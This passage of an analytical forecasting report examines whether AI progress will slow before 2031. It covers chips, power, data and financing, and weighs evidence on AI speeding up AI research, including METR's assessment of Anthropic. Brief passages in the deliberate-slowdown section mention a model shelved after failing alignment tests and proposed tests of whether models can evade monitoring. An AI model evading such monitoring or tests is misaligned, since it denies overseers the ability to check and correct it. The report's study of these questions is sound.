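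His prediction about business has been more accurate. Prices have fallen and competition has grown, as he expected in 2023, and he can still point to missing profits. Models are also still unreliable, especially on open-ended work. None of this implies that capabilities have stopped improving. A slowdown before 2031 therefore depends less on the exponent in a scaling law than on whether customers and investors will keep paying for exponential growth in the inputs.

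## Whether computing power, money and revenue can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 3,000. Companies would have to find enough chips, electricity and money, or improve their methods enough to need less of each. Some of these inputs will almost certainly grow more slowly before 2031. How much that would slow growth in AI capability depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without ever more computing power.

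### Chips, electricity and text

The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 chip reached the market just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 created demand for it. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any such slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

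Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that companies' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agent on a long task produces text one token at a time and keeps rereading the record of its work, so its speed depends on a chip's memory as well as how fast the chip does arithmetic. Newer chips are much better at this kind of work. The extra capacity lets companies run more agents, or let each one think for longer, without buying chips at the same pace.

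Data centres have grown at a similar speed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing power per watt at the largest sites has improved by roughly 40% a year.

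If the power needed by the largest site kept doubling every 10 months, it would reach about 66,000 megawatts by the end of 2031, as much as 80 cities the size of San Diego use. A site can go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits, so forecasters can partly see the supply that will be available through 2028. They have much less evidence about 2029 through 2031.

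Leading AI companies can temporarily increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If the leading developers use 40% of the total, an illustrative figure, and their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in about two years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as chip production.

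The supply of text is also limited. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run that used all 300 trillion would need about 270 times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year from 10²⁶ operations, it would reach that level in three and a half years. Many developers use more text per parameter than Chinchilla did, so they would use all the text sooner. But they can also reuse text, generate it with other models, or devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning, which needs problems with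 checkable answers rather than more text.

### What continued growth would cost

Money will probably run short before land or text. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information. The total investment could approach $7 trillion. Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle is lower, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, but even at that price 156 gigawatts would cost about $5 trillion.

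Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. Suppose that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, in line with the gain per watt. To keep the supply of new chips growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise by almost 80% a year, to about $18 trillion in 2031. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would require only about $1.4 trillion in 2031. Growth would therefore slow to roughly 1.5-fold a year if investment stayed near its present level, even without a crash or a loss of faith in AI.

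Individual companies face the same constraint sooner. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Five more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to $41 trillion a year, more than the current annual output of the US economy.

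Analysts disagree about how soon financing will become a constraint. The Information argues that capital has overtaken chips as the main bottleneck, since data centres take years to finance and build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building programme that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest developers plan to spend far more than they earn and perhaps more than they could raise by themselves. Larger companies have supplied much of the money so far. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw down savings. Investors may be willing to fund this for several years, but they will want to see revenue first,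 which wasn't necessary when the companies could pay from their profits.

### Better methods

Improved methods let a company train an equally capable model with less compute. In the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If that is right, methods have contributed more to recent progress than growth in training compute has.

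In December 2026 Kaplan went further and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The largest training run whose size Epoch AI knows, that of Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, more than 50 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

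backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. Anthropic may have kept many of its models small to make them cheap to run, and trained only a few with all the compute it could spare.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take little time on the hardware that companies now have. The New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so the site could complete the run in about four days. A leading company must therefore use most of its compute for work other than the final training of its released models, chiefly running experiments and answering customers.

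Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. The growth rates inferred from them would still be correct if the estimates were off by the same factor every year. But if the error has grown, outsiders have attributed to compute some of the progress that came from better methods, and the sixfold figure is too low.

OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. These rates come from two straight lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Chip supply did not accelerate nearly as much, so better methods are a natural explanation, though OpenAI may also have devoted a much larger share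 of its compute to pretraining.

There are reasons not to extend that line for long. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, and adds that measures of capability did not accelerate nearly as much. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of test text is small. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the change is an artefact, but he reads the same data as showing almost no pretraining progress in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Part of the recent fall may therefore be OpenAI catching up on work it neglected while concentrating on reasoning models.

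### How much a slowdown in computing power would matter

Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold a year and computing power grows fourfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 24-fold. If growth in computing power slows to 1.5-fold and efficiency is unaffected, effective compute still grows ninefold. An index that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute would slow in the ratio

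ln 9 / ln 24 = 2.20 / 3.18 = 0.69,

so it would rise about 31% more slowly. A collapse in the growth of hardware would then be a fairly modest event for capabilities.

This result depends on efficiency being independent of compute. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and those need chips too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which they do. Becker works at METR. They write the time horizon as some function of AC, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, and assume that efficiency improves according to

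dA/dt = k · A^(1−b) · E^λ.

E is the compute spent on experiments and k is a constant. λ sets how much more progress extra experiments bring, and b sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^b. This can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

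growth rate of A = (λ/b) · growth rate of E.

If experiments and training each take a fixed share of total compute, both terms of effective compute grow in proportion to the total. The horizon and compute also both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude from these two points that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

The difference between the two assumptions is large. The first row of the table below shows a horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, while compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. The other rows assume that compute growth slows permanently, first with efficiency growth unaffected and then with it slowing in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

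| Growth in computing power a year | Growth in efficiency a year | Effective compute a year | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 4 months | about 390,000 hours |
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold | 5.8 months | about 16,000 hours |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 13.7 months | about 250 hours |

Sixteen thousand hours is about eight years of one person's work, and 250 hours is about six weeks. Growth is exponential in every row.

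Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with about the same slope in both families (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 when they replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same loss). The line flattened somewhat at the upper end, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covered only how compute lengthens horizons, not whether efficiency gains depend on compute for experiments, which is the assumption that separates the second row from the third.

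They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, which implied that its compute would grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown.

The model's projected dates now look too late, though this doesn't refute the model. In November 2026 the best AI systems had a horizon of about 40 hours, only two doublings short of a working month. At the recent pace they would reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Because horizons would already be that long, a slowdown in 2028 would mostly delay horizons of many months or years.

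Kaplan's figures fit either assumption. The small training runs show that a company can advance without enlarging the final run, as one would expect if methods improve without more compute. But Anthropic's total spending on compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some new methods also bring large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations might make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would run out, although Davidson thinks they distort companies' own measurements of progress very little.

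The truth probably lies between the second and third rows. Progress depends on researchers' ideas as well as their experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that the slowdown is milder if research labour keeps growing while compute does not. Their main model leaves out labour, including any that AI systems supply, so it excludes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. For a forecaster who expects AI to take over much of the research, the model's projection is close to a lower bound on progress.

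### Revenue as funding and as evidence

Revenue matters in a forecast because it funds the next generation of chips and is a sign of what the models can do outside a test. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue grew about as fast as its compute spending had been growing, as it must if sales are to cover future compute costs. OpenAI still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter.

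OpenAI's sales then seemed to stall. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. If revenue had been tripling every year, it would have risen by about 20%, or some $10 billion, in that time. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short a period to show that growth has ended, but flat sales are awkward for a company that, according to Radar Digital, expects to burn through $45 billion in cash.

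The flat autumn is very weak evidence about capabilities. OpenAI released a much stronger model during those months, and customers may have moved to a competitor or waited for prices to fall. A shortage of chips can also hold revenue down while demand is rising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand in April, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so they risk losing money on capacity they don't need or losing customers they can't serve.

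Revenue matters much more as a source of funding. If it keeps tripling each year, investors have good reason to keep paying for compute that grows nearly as fast. If it grows by half each year, growth in compute will eventually have to slow to a similar rate, plus whatever cheaper chips add. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Sellers therefore have to find vastly more use for their models just to keep revenue steady, though lower prices also make many new uses worthwhile.

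### Why the economy may respond slowly

Even very capable models might take a long time to earn enough to support this investment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Only the first can happen as fast as AI research. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones wherever mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers will want evidence from real use before they rely on AI.

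The US economy has gained from building AI, but national statistics do not yet show a comparable gain from using it. Epoch AI calculates that spending on data centres, hardware and networks came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

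These figures are a poor test of whether capabilities are growing exponentially. OpenAI's annualised revenue is less than 0.2% of US output, so its customers could gain several times what they pay without visibly changing the national average. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about economic effects, so a forecaster could accept all of it and still expect time horizons to double every four months through 2027.

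The argument that organisations will adopt AI slowly has more bearing on 2029 and after. Investors are paying for data centres now because they expect sales to catch up within a few years. If organisations take a decade or more to rearrange their work around AI, the sales will come too late for many of those investors, and the money for the next round of growth will be harder to raise. Slow adoption could therefore slow progress in the laboratory too. AI companies can partly avoid this by using their models in their own research, which they can reorganise without anyone else's permission.

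### Deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments may also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model delays the public record of progress more than progress itself, because the company can keep using the model internally and training the next one. OpenAI's published loss figures, which measure models' prediction error, include an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2.

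The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay, "We must pace the frontier", when he published OpenAI's losses on 22 November. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the White House Accords, in which AI companies had already agreed to set shared safety standards.

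A limit on loss would slow capabilities less than it might seem to, because companies could put their compute into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan objects to relying on such a limit partly for this reason. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with outside evaluators who have inside access to the companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would help less than other proposals, and that developers could game it. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would score badly at predicting any text that contained one.

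Governments enforcing a slowdown would probably try to monitor large clusters of chips, and Kaplan's figures imply that this would get harder. As backslashN observes, many proposals for international agreements assume that dangerous models need more compute than anyone could assemble unnoticed. At 40% of full speed, 20,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under five months. A developer outside the agreement would still need the methods, but if those spread, governments would have to look for smaller clusters every year.

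How much a pause or limit on AI development changes a forecast depends on how long it lasts. If every leading developer stopped for six months and then resumed at the old pace, a time horizon that doubles every four months would be about a third as long in 2031 as it would have been without the pause. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. A limit that developers kept in force for years would also lower the growth rate. So far, developers have published proposals for a limit but have not agreed on where to set it or who would check compliance.

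## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this help is already large, capabilities could keep improving quickly even after growth in computing power slows. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work. Estimates for programmers and AI researchers range from slightly below 1, meaning AI slows people down, to about 12. Much of the spread is because some studies timed single tasks, while others counted a person's output or tracked how fast a company's models improve.

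### Timed trials with programmers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI mostly on tasks that suit it, making it look more helpful than it is. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

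In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that write and run code themselves. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
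| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

The later results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero effect. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

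A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine five-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4% each, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The trial would measure a 30% saving in total working time if it included all ten tasks, but only 4% if the developer withheld the 20-hour task.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken, since they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound and a poor guide to the real effect. Paying more for a shorter, stricter trial might reduce these problems, but nobody has published one with the models of late 2026. The first trial is still useful, mainly because it showed that people can be wrong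 even about whether AI is speeding them up.

### Self-reports and counts of code

Anthropic has often asked its staff how much AI helps them. In one early survey, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, suspected that these numbers were inflated. By March 2026 the median had risen to 4x.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in May and thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also doubted the fourfold figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asks for a survey of employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means. Someone who finishes four times as many tasks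 may be doing many that were not worth doing before. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to make the company's overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, which is not directly comparable with a fourfold gain in one person's output.

Counts of code don't rely on people's impressions, which can be faulty. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

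Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in July 2026 what eight times as much code would imply for research, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. He starts from a standard economic formula for work that needs two inputs:

Y = n^β · o^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, n is the amount of code, o is the amount of other work researchers do, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is one half and n rises eightfold while o stays the same, Y rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

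The formula assumes a particular elasticity, a measure of how well code can substitute for other work, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of elasticities. At a low elasticity, code is of little use without more thinking and writing, while at a high one it can largely replace them.

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time on code now | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
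| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the assumed speed-up in coding has to match the eightfold rise in code produced. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to explain the rise.

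The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixed at one half for simplicity. The basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%. The quality of the code also matters. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the new code may also be nearly worthless. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for monitoring long agent runs, which nobody would have built by hand.

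Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone. This estimate is better grounded than the survey answers, but plausible values of β differ by a factor of two, which is a larger difference than any refinement to the model would make. A reader of Kwa's post described a team that could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before, an effect that line counts would not show.

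### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the speed of every researcher does not double the rate at which models improve, because experiments also need chips. Greenblatt has proposed that progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 · (computing power for research)^0.45.

If labour doubles and the chip supply stays the same, methods improve 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling the pace requires about 3.5 times as much labour.

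Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI assistance does not directly speed up growth in training compute, the other source of progress. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. Computing power then supplies 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale and methods supply 56%. If u is the uplift to labour, the pace of overall progress compared with the old pace is

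0.44 + 0.56 · u^0.55.

| Uplift to research labour | Pace of progress in methods | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Eight times as much code could therefore mean researchers who are 2.8 times as fast and models that improve 1.4 times as fast. This is why Anthropic could report large gains for its staff in spring 2026 and still say that its overall acceleration was well below a factor of two.

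Cotra worked backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Methods would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, and labour would need an uplift of about four to nine. Sustaining that pace would take a larger uplift, because ideas get harder to find and researchers who use up the easy ones twice as fast need steadily more help. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates an uplift of around 10, with a great deal of uncertainty. A tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days to work in for every calendar day. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, because the larger group would have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

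The exponents in these formulas are educated guesses, and nobody has measured them inside an AI company. Small changes in an exponent matter when the uplift is large. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.55, a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress only 1.6 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided most of these assumptions by measuring the pace of Anthropic's progress directly and then judging how much of any change came from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public. The fullest summary of the arrangements is *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held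 about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published its findings on 5 November.

The central public evidence is the AECI. Faster progress appears on it as a steeper line, as it does on Epoch AI's index. METR could include models that Anthropic had never released. It dated models by the day most employees got access, so a delay before public release would not distort the trend.

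Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimated the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumed spread of difficulty among tasks. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ran from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these estimates fitted the data about equally well. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that models tuned too closely to the benchmarks could have raised the estimate.

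When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Its other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's series more. Any such ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic's true earlier pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent scores would give a factor of about 1.45.

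METR's broader judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR based this partly on internal measurements that Anthropic would not let it publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgement.

### A jump, a catch-up or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's previous models in spring 2026, and one large jump can look like a steeper trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the model may have belonged to a larger class of model trained with more compute than usual, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone fit this explanation fairly well. The main evidence against it comes from the unreleased models, which continued along the steeper line after Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated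 acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a change in slope could both have happened. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that it matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. The chart has too few models, and its error bars are too wide, to establish whether there was a jump, a change in slope, or both.

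*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread that began in 2024, raised a more fundamental objection after METR published its findings. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at a different time, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were then too weak to have caused it.

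This account also explains why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers, since they had already made the same change. It is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models drove the earlier speed-up across the industry. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's trend should now stay straight, as OpenAI's did. If AI is instead contributing more and more to AI research, the trend should bend upwards again.

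METR had already said that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has kept progress fast since then. If coding agents were the reason, OpenAI should be showing a second acceleration, because its researchers have them too. The recent steep fall in its pretraining loss could be one, but its models' measured capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much. Catch-up therefore remains a serious alternative explanation for the first part of Anthropic's acceleration, and outsiders have too little evidence to rule it out for the rest.

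### How much of the change came from AI?

METR guessed, partly by ruling out other causes, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but it had no decisive evidence of AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how large that role was.

The interviews gave mixed evidence on how much AI had sped up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence because people had answered with little thought. Researchers also said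 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw early signs of this.

METR's figures imply a much smaller uplift than 12. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 5 by the formula above. Cotra's estimate of 10 is higher mainly because it includes the extra help that researchers need as ideas become harder to find.

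Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80%, arguing in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI let researchers prepare more experiments, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips to run those experiments. Research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, and counting the growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If the share is half, AI alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of only about 3, close to Kwa's range for the spring.

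The objection depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew beyond its earlier trend, which Anthropic has not published. Research compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so only growth beyond that trend could help explain an acceleration. How to divide the credit between AI and chips is also partly a matter of convention, because if AI made the extra chips worth using, the gain would not have happened without AI. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a speed-up that needs chips to grow in step with AI labour will weaken when growth in the chip supply slows.

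### From one company to a wider forecast

METR compared Anthropic's pace of progress before and after a date, with no comparison company that lacked AI assistance. This design is good at detecting a change in pace but poor at isolating its cause. The study also covers only one year of faster progress, during which Anthropic hired people, changed its methods and trained larger models.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) rejects the strongest version of some economists' view that speeding up only one input to research barely speeds up progress, because the other input holds it back. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, even though labour has sped up and computing power has not. A shortage of chips could still slow progress later. The argument also relies on METR's attribution, and it would be weaker if Tadepalli is right about research compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building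 AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

The AECI is also limited by its benchmarks, which use tasks with clear answers and in some cases are close to saturation. In METR's separate November evaluation, models did much worse at designing new tests and judging arguments, which resemble the parts of research that are hardest to automate. A company could double its rate of progress on the AECI while its models improve more slowly at the judgement needed to automate research.

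METR's time horizons do not show this doubling in the pace of progress. The longest horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026. That is three doublings in about a year, no faster than the trend METR had already found for models released since 2024. At twice that pace, the longest horizon would have reached hundreds of hours. The comparison is rough because the newest horizons depend on estimated human times and include only released models from several companies. The mismatch is smaller for the all-developer factor of 1.4, but it is still a reason not to halve METR's published doubling time based on the AECI.

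### What Anthropic withheld

METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any private information from the published text. METR's account lacks key evidence, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own. METR reported this rationale without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

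METR had wider access than any previous outside group, but that access was incomplete. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks that METR disclosed, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

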